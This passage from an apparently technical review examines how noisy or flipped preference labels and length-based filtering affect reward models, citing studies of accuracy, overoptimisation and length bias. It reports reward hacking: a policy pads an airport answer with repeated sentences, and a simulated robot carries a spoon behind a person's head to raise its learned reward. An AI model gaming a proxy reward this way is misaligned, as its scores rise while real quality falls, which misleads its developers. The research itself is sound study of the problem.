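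Shen and colleagues also entered each test pair in both orders, so the first response wins in exactly half the entries. As they point out, a model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning then has a calibration error of zero, even though it cannot rank anything. A falling calibration error is therefore an improvement only if accuracy does not also fall.

### How quickly the margin shrinks

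The choice-blindness study of annotators described earlier also tested reward models. Wu trained two, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), on the full HH-RLHF training set with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random. Wu used five random seeds at each noise level for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, then measured the average margin on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels.

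Wu estimates from a curve fitted to the results that the average margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. In the ideal calculation, the margin for a nearly even pair halves when $1-2p = 0.5$, at a flip rate of 25%. The margin for a clearer pair halves at a lower flip rate, about 19% when $P = 0.9$. DeBERTa's figure is therefore roughly what one would expect if many of its margins were large.

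Gemma's margin halves at a higher flip rate than the ideal calculation allows for any single pair. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, but the two models here also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate. One pass through the data may also have been too little training for Gemma to reach its ideal margins on the unflipped labels, which would have left it less margin to lose. With only five flip rates, the exact halving point also depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

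Halving the margins is not harmful in itself. If every score were cut in half, the ranking would stay the same, and in reinforcement learning the effect would be equivalent to doubling the penalty $\beta$, which the developer can adjust. The harm comes from changes in order, and here DeBERTa's results are more informative:

| Flip rate | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the unflipped model |
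|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

With 50% of labels flipped, the model ranked responses at chance and was useless for choosing between sampled responses, so 17.4 points was about all the accuracy it could lose. With 30% flipped, it lost 4.5 points, about a quarter of that. It still kept about 93% of its peak accuracy, in line with most of the 2024 figures.

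Two reward models can have almost the same accuracy and still rank many pairs differently, as the last column shows. With 10% of labels flipped, the model reversed its ranking on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, judged by the test labels. The flips did not cause all of these reversals, because two models trained on identical labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

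The other results match the 2024 findings. As the flip rate rose to 50%, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero, while confident errors did not become more common. The remaining differences between its scores depended more on response length.

HH-RLHF already contained errors before these flips. Wu estimates the existing noise at 10% to 15%, lower than the 25% that the dataset's agreement rate would imply if every disagreement were an error. If a share $q$ of labels is already wrong at random, flipping a further share $p$ gives a total error rate of $p + q - 2pq$, because some flips correct existing errors. With 15% already wrong, DeBERTa's halving point would correspond to a total error rate of 26%, and Gemma's to 38%.

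### Flips on easy and hard pairs

Real labelling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, since people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Wu also flipped 30% of labels in two uneven ways. One version flipped the pairs with the largest margins (easy pairs), and the other flipped those with the smallest margins (hard pairs).

Flipping the labels on hard pairs removed nearly all of the preference signal in both models, while flipping those on easy pairs left most of it. After hard flips, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unflipped labels, compared with 23% after easy flips. Flipping 30% of labels, all on hard pairs, did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random.

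Random flips at 30% preserve the order because most labels for each kind of pair are still correct. Targeted flips can have the same overall rate but reverse every label within the selected group, so the model is consistently trained on the wrong preference for that kind of pair. The average flip rate is therefore a poor guide to the effect of wrong labels when the errors are concentrated in one part of the data.

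It is harder to explain why the hard flips did more damage. Labels on nearly even pairs carry little information, so reversing them should do little harm. Wu argues that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. This is true when the labels are correct, because the model soon ranks easy pairs well and their gradients shrink. But a wrongly labelled easy pair has the largest gradient, as in the worked example at the start of the report.

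Wu's paper does not state which model's margins determined whether a pair was easy or hard. This could matter because a low margin can mean either that two responses are equally good or that a particular model does not distinguish between them. In the second case, reversing the label would remove real information. The experiment is strong evidence that it matters where the errors fall, but its finding that errors on hard pairs are worse needs to be repeated with a clearer measure of difficulty.

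### Replacing labels is not the same as flipping them

Some datasets record how strongly an annotator preferred a response. HelpSteer2, for example, uses seven levels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 for a tie. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model on these labels, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The model learns to score responses, and it also learns thresholds that divide the possible differences between two responses' scores into seven bands, one for each level.

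One test replaced between 25% and 100% of the labels with levels drawn at random. A replaced label isn't always wrong, because three of the seven levels favour the first response, three favour the second and one is a tie. A label that expressed a preference therefore has a 3 in 7 chance of keeping its direction and the same chance of being reversed, so replacing 25% of labels reverses only about 11% of preferences. The table gives the benchmark results, with the expected shares of reversals and new ties added.

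| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

If a tie counts as half a reversal, replacing a given share of labels distorts the direction of preferences about as much as flipping half that share. Replacing 50% is thus comparable to flipping 25%, so "50% random noise" in this experiment does not mean 50% flips. On RewardBench, replacing 50% removed a quarter of the model's advantage over chance, about the same proportion that DeBERTa lost at a flip rate of 30%. The match is only rough because the models, data and test pairs were all different.

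With 25% of labels replaced, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that it matches the baseline. The drop may partly be chance, because the same model's results moved up and down by similar amounts under a milder kind of noise.

For the milder noise, they shifted labels by one level, up or down with equal probability. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, and the highest figure came from the run in which every label was subject to the shift. They credit the learned thresholds with absorbing systematic bias. But a one-level shift can't reverse a preference; at most, it turns a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference. The shifts also went both ways at random, so they did not test systematic bias in the usual sense, such as that of an annotator who always exaggerates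 or always favours the longer response.

### What the theory guarantees

The algebra for random flips assumes a perfect fit. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study what can be guaranteed when training steps and preference pairs are both limited. Their theory covers DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. All three train the policy directly, so the result concerns the implicit reward model.

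The setting is much simpler than ordinary preference data. Prompts fall into two groups, and each response is a single token. The correct preference is $y_+$ over $y_-$ in the first group and the reverse in the second. The language model turns each prompt into a $d$-dimensional unit vector. The vectors in each group cluster around a mean direction, and a parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly. Errors flip each label with probability $\varepsilon$.

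The first training step moves the model along the difference between the average vectors of the two labelled groups. Flips put some prompts into the wrong group, which on average shortens this difference to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its original length without changing its direction. Random variation in the sample rotates it by an amount that shrinks as the number of pairs $N$ grows. Training works if the shortened difference is still large compared with this variation. In the analysis, training also stops early enough that the boundary between the groups stays close to where the first step put it.

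Under these conditions, Im and Li prove that the share of new pairs ranked wrongly is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$, provided that the flip rate satisfies

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

The first formula does not include the flip rate, so as long as the rate stays below the limit, the guaranteed error is the same tiny number whether 5% or 30% of labels are wrong. More data moves the limit closer to 50%. For loosely clustered groups, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on the flip rate as in the simple calculation above.

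The theory also predicts that the expected error is exactly one half at a flip rate of 50% and changes almost linearly with the flip rate near that point. This is because flipping the opposite set of labels produces a model with exactly opposite predictions, so the expected error at a flip rate of 60% is one minus the error at 40%.

Taken literally, though, the guarantee does not apply to any real preference dataset. The formal version of the theorem requires the two mean directions to be at least 157 degrees apart, almost opposite, and $N$ to be large relative to that angle. Meeting both conditions takes more than 26 billion pairs, while HH-RLHF has about 160,000. The theorem also assumes that training and test pairs come from the same distribution, so it does not apply once a policy begins to produce new kinds of response.

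The experiments suggest that the pattern holds well beyond those conditions. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 pairs, a larger share of labels could be flipped before accuracy fell when the groups were more tightly clustered or the dataset was larger. Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on short answers to statements about two behaviours, a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades. The model's vectors separated the two sides much more clearly for acausal trades, and it took more flips to lower accuracy on that behaviour.

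Separation depends on the model as well as the data. On the safety-precautions statements, the distance between the two group averages was 3.3 for a 3B model, 5.1 for the 8B model and 7.2 for its instruction-tuned version. Models with greater separation also lost less accuracy when labels were flipped. This may be another reason why the chat version of Llama 2 lost less than the base version in the 2024 experiment.

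Im and Li also consider errors that become more likely as a pair gets closer, and reach nearly the same guarantee. In their model, even a very close pair has the wrong label less than half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the hard group. The severe damage from Wu's flips therefore doesn't contradict their result.

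## Does a reward model trained on noisy labels still guide a policy well?

A reward model trained on noisy labels often still guides a policy well if the errors are random, the dataset is large and the developer stops optimising in time. Held-out accuracy doesn't show whether those conditions hold, because it weights every test pair equally, whereas optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. The more responses a policy samples, the more likely it is to find an overrated one.

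### Equal accuracy, different choices

Suppose a policy writes ten summaries of the beach post, with true quality from 1 to 10. One reward model swaps neighbours in the ranking, so it puts 9 above 10, 7 above 8 and so on. Another ranks everything correctly except the summary of quality 5, which it puts first, perhaps because it is the longest. Ten summaries make 45 pairs, and each model gets five of them wrong, so both are 89% accurate.

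We draw N of the ten summaries at random and keep the one each model scores highest. The table gives the average true quality of the summary each model selects.

| N | Perfect model | Model that swaps neighbours | Model that overrates one summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

At N = 2, which is close to what a held-out test measures, the two flawed models perform similarly. At N = 10, one of them always picks the summary of quality 5, which is worse than choosing at random. The score it assigns to its selected summary still rises as N increases, so a developer who watched only that score would wrongly conclude that the summaries were improving.

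Label noise affects best-of-N only if it changes how the reward model ranks responses. Noise that only shrinks the margins between scores has no effect, but changes near the top of the ranking do more harm as N grows.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the gold-model method to measure this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

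They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N this has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Best-of-64 gives a KL of 3.2, best-of-1,000 gives 5.9 and best-of-60,000 gives 10. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gain in gold score for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning:

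$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality first improves, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement fades and reverses. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-N peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, quality would peak at a KL of 6.25, or about N = 1,400. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The two methods have separate coefficients, and reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same proxy score, so a given KL does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both.

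Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They also found that larger proxies and more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

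### Wasted effort and reversed gains

Scoring errors don't always make quality fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the reward model's errors have the same variance as the true quality, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. The model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, and best-of-N would deliver 71% of the gain possible with a perfect reward model. If the error variance doubled, accuracy would fall to about 70% and the gain to 58% of the maximum. Optimisation would be less efficient, but increasing N would always improve quality.

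The gold scores in the experiments did eventually fall, so some of the errors must have been more harmful. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the training data, at lengths beyond which adding more no longer improves them. The error is small on the training distribution and grows as the policy moves away from it. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to account for most of the $\beta$ term.

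The effect of noisy labels on a policy therefore depends on the type of error they produce. If wrong labels add independent error to the scores, the policy improves more slowly. If they make the reward model depend more on cues such as length, the policy may get worse.

The original curves cannot settle this question because they were based on noise-free labels, which always favoured the response with the higher gold score. The team also tried drawing labels at random instead, but reported only, in a footnote, that the results were noisier.

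### Overoptimisation with a quarter of labels wrong

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and added label noise. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of their proxies had 44 million, and their gold model, which was trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. They trained proxies on 46,000 pairs, using either the gold model's labels or the same labels with 25% flipped.

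They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. This makes the test harsher than they intended, because annotators with an error rate of only 15% can disagree 25% of the time.

Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation difficult to observe with correct labels, even with N as high as 12,500. They used noisy labels to make it visible when they reproduced the earlier curves. This suggests that noise makes quality start to fall sooner. They say this result agrees with label-noise experiments in AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on learning from human feedback.

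Reinforcement learning against a single proxy reward model trained on noisy labels also overoptimised. A KL penalty of 0.2 prevented this but considerably reduced the policy's final quality.

When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, one policy trained against a single proxy reward model named the right airport and then wrote several versions of the sentence "It is a major hub for a variety of airlines." Coste and colleagues think the proxy had learned to reward long answers whatever they contained.

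They also trained five reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds. With noisy labels, the five models' scores for the same policy response varied much more, even at the start of reinforcement learning. When they trained a policy on the average of the five scores, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. Noisy pairs apparently made the scores of new responses depend more on the random seed. Penalising this variance is one possible remedy and an alternative to filtering.

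### More comparisons with a third of labels changed

If noise makes each comparison less informative, more comparisons should help make up for it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, with and without noise.

Their theory treats optimisation as choosing one response from many whose true rewards vary independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses. If only a fraction $p$ of those are suitable answers to a given prompt, the data holds information about roughly $2pM$ candidates. The best of $L$ draws from a normal distribution averages at most $s\sqrt{2\log L}$ above the mean, which limits what any policy can gain from the data. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence caps the gain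 separately at $s\sqrt{2K}$. Together these give

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Optimising beyond a KL of about $\log(pM)$ therefore brings little benefit and risks overoptimisation. The same ceiling applies to noisy labels, because the argument doesn't depend on whether the labels are right. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come close to the ceiling with noisy data by comparing every pair within a set of responses and ranking each response by its share of wins. As the set grows, each response is compared with more others, so the noise in its share of wins averages out.

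Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Another model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the team split them into 300 pairs per prompt. Each response appeared in only one comparison, so a reward model could average out the noise only by combining evidence from similar responses. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

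In the clean runs, the label always favoured the response with the higher gold score. In the noisy runs, the team drew each label at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability from the two gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they then used each proxy to pick the top-scoring of N responses, with N up to 8,192. They recorded the highest average gain in gold score at any N. They also tested exponential tilting, which makes high-scoring responses more likely rather than picking only the top one, as an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

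The theory predicts that this peak gain rises linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The table gives the R² of the linear fits, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy size | Labels | R², best-of-N | R², exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The trend held with noisy labels, although the fit was looser. Aouad and colleagues suggest that when labels are noisy, the pattern becomes clear only with larger datasets. The "97% to 99%" fit in their abstract applies only to the clean runs, and they report no noisy run for the largest proxy. For the 0.6B proxy with noisy labels, a line in $\log M$ fitted slightly better than one in $\sqrt{\log M}$, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Lines in $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse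 in every run.

Noise could have halved every gain without lowering R², because the team fitted a separate line, with its own height and slope, to each setting. A good fit therefore doesn't show that noise did little harm. The team plots the gold rewards with and without noise but doesn't report how much noise lowered them.

They also used the gold model to find the best N for each proxy. A developer has no gold model and can't find this N from the proxy's score, which keeps rising after the gold score peaks. The experiment therefore measures how good a noisy reward model could be if optimisation stopped at the best N.

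The noise was also milder than one might expect from the 33.6% figure. When two gold scores differ by 0.2, a sampled label marks the worse response as better 45% of the time, compared with 5% when they differ by 3. Most of the changed labels therefore concern pairs where the choice matters little. Unlike uniformly flipped labels, sampled labels also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so with unlimited data a suitable reward model could recover the gold scores.

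### Best-of-64 with flipped labels

Wu tested how uniform label flips affect selection, using the reward models trained on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels flipped. A small language model, Gemma-3n-E4B, wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts from the dataset. Each reward model then picked the response it rated highest from samples of 1 to 64 responses, and a gold model scored that choice.

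Selecting with the reward model trained on unflipped labels raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% it was effectively zero. The reward models' own scores still rose with N at every flip rate, including 50%, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of 8 even when the scores are meaningless. A rising reward model score is therefore no evidence that a policy is improving.

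The gold model in this test was the unflipped reward model, trained on the same HH-RLHF pairs. The 0.335 gain is therefore close to the maximum possible on this measure, and the test could not have revealed overoptimisation of the unflipped model. The test measures how far training on flipped labels moves selection away from the choices of a model trained on the original labels. If the original labels contain errors, the gold model was trained on those errors too, and a noisy proxy that happened to make a better choice would score lower for it.

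The test also applied little optimisation. Best-of-64 has a KL of 3.2, compared with about 8 for the largest samples in Aouad and colleagues and Coste and colleagues. At a KL of 3.2, a noisy reward model may still be on the rising part of its curve. Wu acknowledges that the test doesn't replace full reinforcement learning.

The model trained with 50% of labels flipped tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between score and length. Labels flipped half the time cannot favour long or short answers, so this tendency must have come from the model or the way it learns. In the models trained with fewer flips, the linear correlation with length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. This growing dependence on length could cause overoptimisation rather than just slower improvement, but best-of-64 is too weak a test to tell.

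### Closer to the truth on the wrong distribution

Tests with simulated robots show more directly how noise can help on the training distribution and hurt elsewhere. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small reward models on comparisons between robot movements, then used reinforcement learning to train robots to maximise the learned reward. The simulator supplied the true reward, so they didn't need another model to estimate it.

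In one task, a robot arm has to feed a person with a spoon. A reward model trained on 52,326 correctly labelled comparisons reached 97.6% accuracy on test pairs, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. Nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon towards the back of the head, which at first also brings it nearer to the mouth. The robot got an even higher learned reward by carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

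The team then drew the labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities. Where they report the resulting error rate, fewer than 3% of labels were wrong, because most movements differed clearly in quality. They used EPIC to measure the distance between each learned reward and the true one, ignoring differences that would not change the best behaviour. This distance depends on a chosen set of situations, so the same reward can be close to the true one in one set and further away in another.

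| Labels in the feeding task | Distance from true reward, training distribution | Distance from true reward, reinforcement-learning distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The noisy labels produced a reward that was better on its training data but worse in the situations the robot encountered during reinforcement learning. Test accuracy was also misleading, because reward models trained on these labels did at least as well on test pairs as those trained on clean labels, yet the robots trained with them did much worse.

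The distances differ by only about 0.03 and are averages over three seeds, and Tien and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between seeds. The reward models were also tiny networks that took a few dozen numbers as input, with none of the knowledge a language model gets from pretraining. The result is evidence that noise can have opposite effects on the two distributions, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in language models.

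The robot experiments suggest a reason for this. Only movements that go behind the head separate "closer to the mouth" from "further back", and the training data contains very few of them, so a handful of wrong labels on those comparisons could matter more than thousands elsewhere. Consistent with this, noise did more harm when the reward model also received irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles. With those inputs, noisy labels increased a measure of how far the robot's behaviour moved from the training data from 4.7 to 13.2. Without them, it rose only from 7.0 to 8.0. In another task, where a robot arm reached for a target, noise increased the shift with a medium-sized dataset and slightly reduced it with a large one.

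### Why some experiments find noise harmless

Dataset size explains part of the disagreement. When the two responses in each pair are almost equally likely to be preferred, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped at random holds about as much information as a clean dataset one-sixth the size. If peak gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, cutting 300,000 comparisons to an effective 50,000 would reduce it by 7%, while cutting 600 to 100 would reduce it by 15%. The loss could be greater near the threshold below which Gao and colleagues found that their proxy reward models learned little. For example, 6,000 comparisons with 30% flipped would be equivalent to about 1,000 clean ones, which is below that threshold.

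This calculation assumes that errors average out as data accumulates. Labels sampled from Bradley-Terry probabilities satisfy that assumption fairly well, which helps explain why the scaling trend persisted. But collecting more data doesn't help if the errors are concentrated in one kind of comparison, because the new pairs contain the same errors. Tien and colleagues even found that adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make the robots perform worse.

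The optimisation method also matters. Best-of-N only chooses among responses sampled from the original policy, and it makes any one of them at most N times more likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can turn a response that was almost impossible at the start into the policy's usual answer, as happened with the spoon behind the head. A noisy reward model that works well for best-of-64 may therefore fail under long reinforcement learning, where it has to score responses unlike any in its training data.

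Held-out loss gives limited warning of overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. Coste and colleagues found that small differences in validation loss did not predict robustness. Among five reward models trained on the same clean labels with different seeds, the one with the highest validation loss avoided overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did not.

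All of the language-model experiments also rely on a gold model, so they cannot show where that model's judgements depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their own experiments. If the annotators behind the gold model favoured long answers, the experiment will count extra length as an improvement.

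## What happens when length-imbalanced pairs are removed?

A reward model that overrates long answers will push a policy to write long answers. To prevent this, some developers remove preference pairs based on the lengths of their responses. Balancing removes pairs until the longer response is preferred as often as the shorter one. A length threshold removes every pair whose responses differ too much in length, but in the remaining pairs the longer response can still be preferred as often as before, or more often.

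### Ten pairs and two filters

Suppose a dataset has ten pairs, and the shorter response in each pair has 100 words. In five pairs the longer response has 120 words, and labellers chose it four times. In the other five it has 300 words, and labellers chose it three times. The table shows which pairs remain if we balance the 120-word and 300-word groups separately, or if we instead drop every pair where one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

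| Longer response | Label | Original pairs | After balancing | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 words | Chosen | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 120 words | Rejected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 words | Chosen | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 300 words | Rejected | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Longer response wins | | 70% | 50% | 80% |

The threshold removes every large difference in length, but the longer response now wins 80% of the time, up from 70%.

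The effect on a reward model could be larger than those percentages suggest. A very simple model that can only add a fixed amount to the score for each extra word illustrates this. When fitted to all ten pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, it adds 0.0026 points per word, so a 300-word answer beats a 100-word answer by 0.53 points and has a 63% chance of being preferred. When fitted to the five pairs left by the threshold, it adds 0.069 points per word, because the longer answer wins 80% of the time with only 20 more words. The same 300-word answer then wins by 13.9 points and is almost certain to be preferred. When fitted to the balanced pairs, the model adds nothing for length.

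We picked these numbers to show what can go wrong. If the longer response won mostly in pairs with large gaps, the threshold would reduce the imbalance. A real reward model also doesn't have to treat every extra word alike. But a threshold removes the comparisons between very long and very short answers that could correct the model's scores for them, and a policy optimised against the model may well start to write very long answers.

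### How a weak cue can dominate the scores

The most detailed experiments on balancing are from 2023 and used models that are several generations old. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of three datasets, starting from Llama 7B, and then optimised policies against these reward models with PPO. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, labelled using users' upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies written by a language model, which was instructed to make one reply helpful and the other unhelpful. The labels come from those instructions, and nobody compared the replies.

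| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's pairwise accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average response before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average response after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Always choosing the longer response would be right only 56% to 63% of the time, yet the reward models' scores correlated closely with length. The correlation in the table is calculated across eight responses to the same prompt, so it does not come from some prompts needing longer answers than others.

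The two figures can differ so much because they measure different things. If a reward model only counted tokens, its scores would have a correlation of 1 with length, but it would be just 55.7% accurate on WebGPT. A weak cue can therefore dominate the scores if the model has learned little else. WebGPT fits this explanation, since its reward model had both the lowest accuracy and the highest correlation with length.

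Optimisation then makes the length cue matter more. If rewards and lengths are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 means that the highest-scoring of eight responses averages about one standard deviation longer than a typical response. PPO can lengthen responses further.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by grouping responses into 20-token ranges and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each range. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. More of the gain remained on Stack, where the original answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to lengthen them.

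They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned rewards. Language models simulating human annotators judged the comparisons, and these models may themselves favour longer responses.

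A length bias among the judges can't explain everything, though. The longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though these responses averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy. Rewarding length can improve content if, as Singhal and colleagues suggest, the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so that the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

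### What balancing did

To balance the data, the team grouped pairs into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs from the larger group until the numbers matched. They then trained new reward models and policies. The win rates below are for the new policies against those trained with the original reward models.

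| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Policy's average response, balanced data (tokens) | not reported | 148 | 82 |
| Policy's win rate, balanced data | not reported | 57% | 44% |

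Accuracy fell on all three datasets, but the test pairs kept their original length imbalance. A model that stops using length loses accuracy on such a test even if it has learned just as much about content. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe the opposite problem in *Loose lips sink ships*: a reward model can do very well on held-out pairs by relying on length.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes this visible by measuring accuracy separately for pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a shorter one. In the ten-pair example, always choosing the longer response is 100% accurate on seven pairs and 0% on the other three, a difference that can't be seen in the overall accuracy of 70%. Singhal and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from losing the length cue and how much from learning less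 about content.

The WebGPT result is poor on either reading. A model that ignored length would be about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, so an overall accuracy of 52.6% suggests that this model learned almost nothing about content. It was also less accurate than always choosing the longer response. The original reward model seems to have learned mostly about length from this dataset.

The loss of training data could also have contributed. Balancing can keep at most 89% of the pairs in WebGPT, 81% in Stack and 74% in RLCD, which is twice the share in which the shorter response won. The actual shares may be lower, because each 10-token group has to be balanced separately. A reward model trained on a random subset of the same size would have shown how much the smaller dataset mattered, but the published comparisons don't include one.

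Of the three, only Stack was a success. Its reward model stopped favouring longer answers, and its accuracy was still well above chance. The new policy wrote shorter answers than even the starting model. The judges preferred these to the standard policy's answers, which averaged 257 tokens, even though the judges may have favoured longer answers.

However, the experiment stopped generation at 256 tokens. The standard policy's answers averaged 257 tokens, so nearly all of them must have hit the limit, and the published samples break off mid-sentence. The judges may have preferred some answers partly because they were complete. That would still be a benefit of balancing, but a smaller one than winning 57% of comparisons because of better content.

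On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation with length, and the judges preferred the standard policy. One possible reason is that length correlates with other qualities. A reply written to be helpful probably contains more specific suggestions than one written to be unhelpful. A reward model that rewards specific suggestions will also score longer responses higher, because they tend to contain more of them. A high correlation with length therefore doesn't prove that a reward model uses length itself, and balancing the number of wins can't remove preferences for every quality that tends to make a response longer.

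### Are a few easy pairs responsible?

Singhal and colleagues offer another explanation for why the bias survives. They trained reward models for five passes over the data and tracked the reward margin on every training pair. Most margins stayed close to zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. Where the margin was large, whether positive or negative, the model had usually given the longer response the higher reward. They conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, may have an outsized influence on the model.

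This pattern results partly from how it was measured. If a model relies on length for any reason, most pairs it confidently ranks correctly will have a longer chosen response, and most pairs it confidently ranks incorrectly will have a shorter one. The margins show that the models used length, or something close to it, but not that they learned this from the easy pairs.

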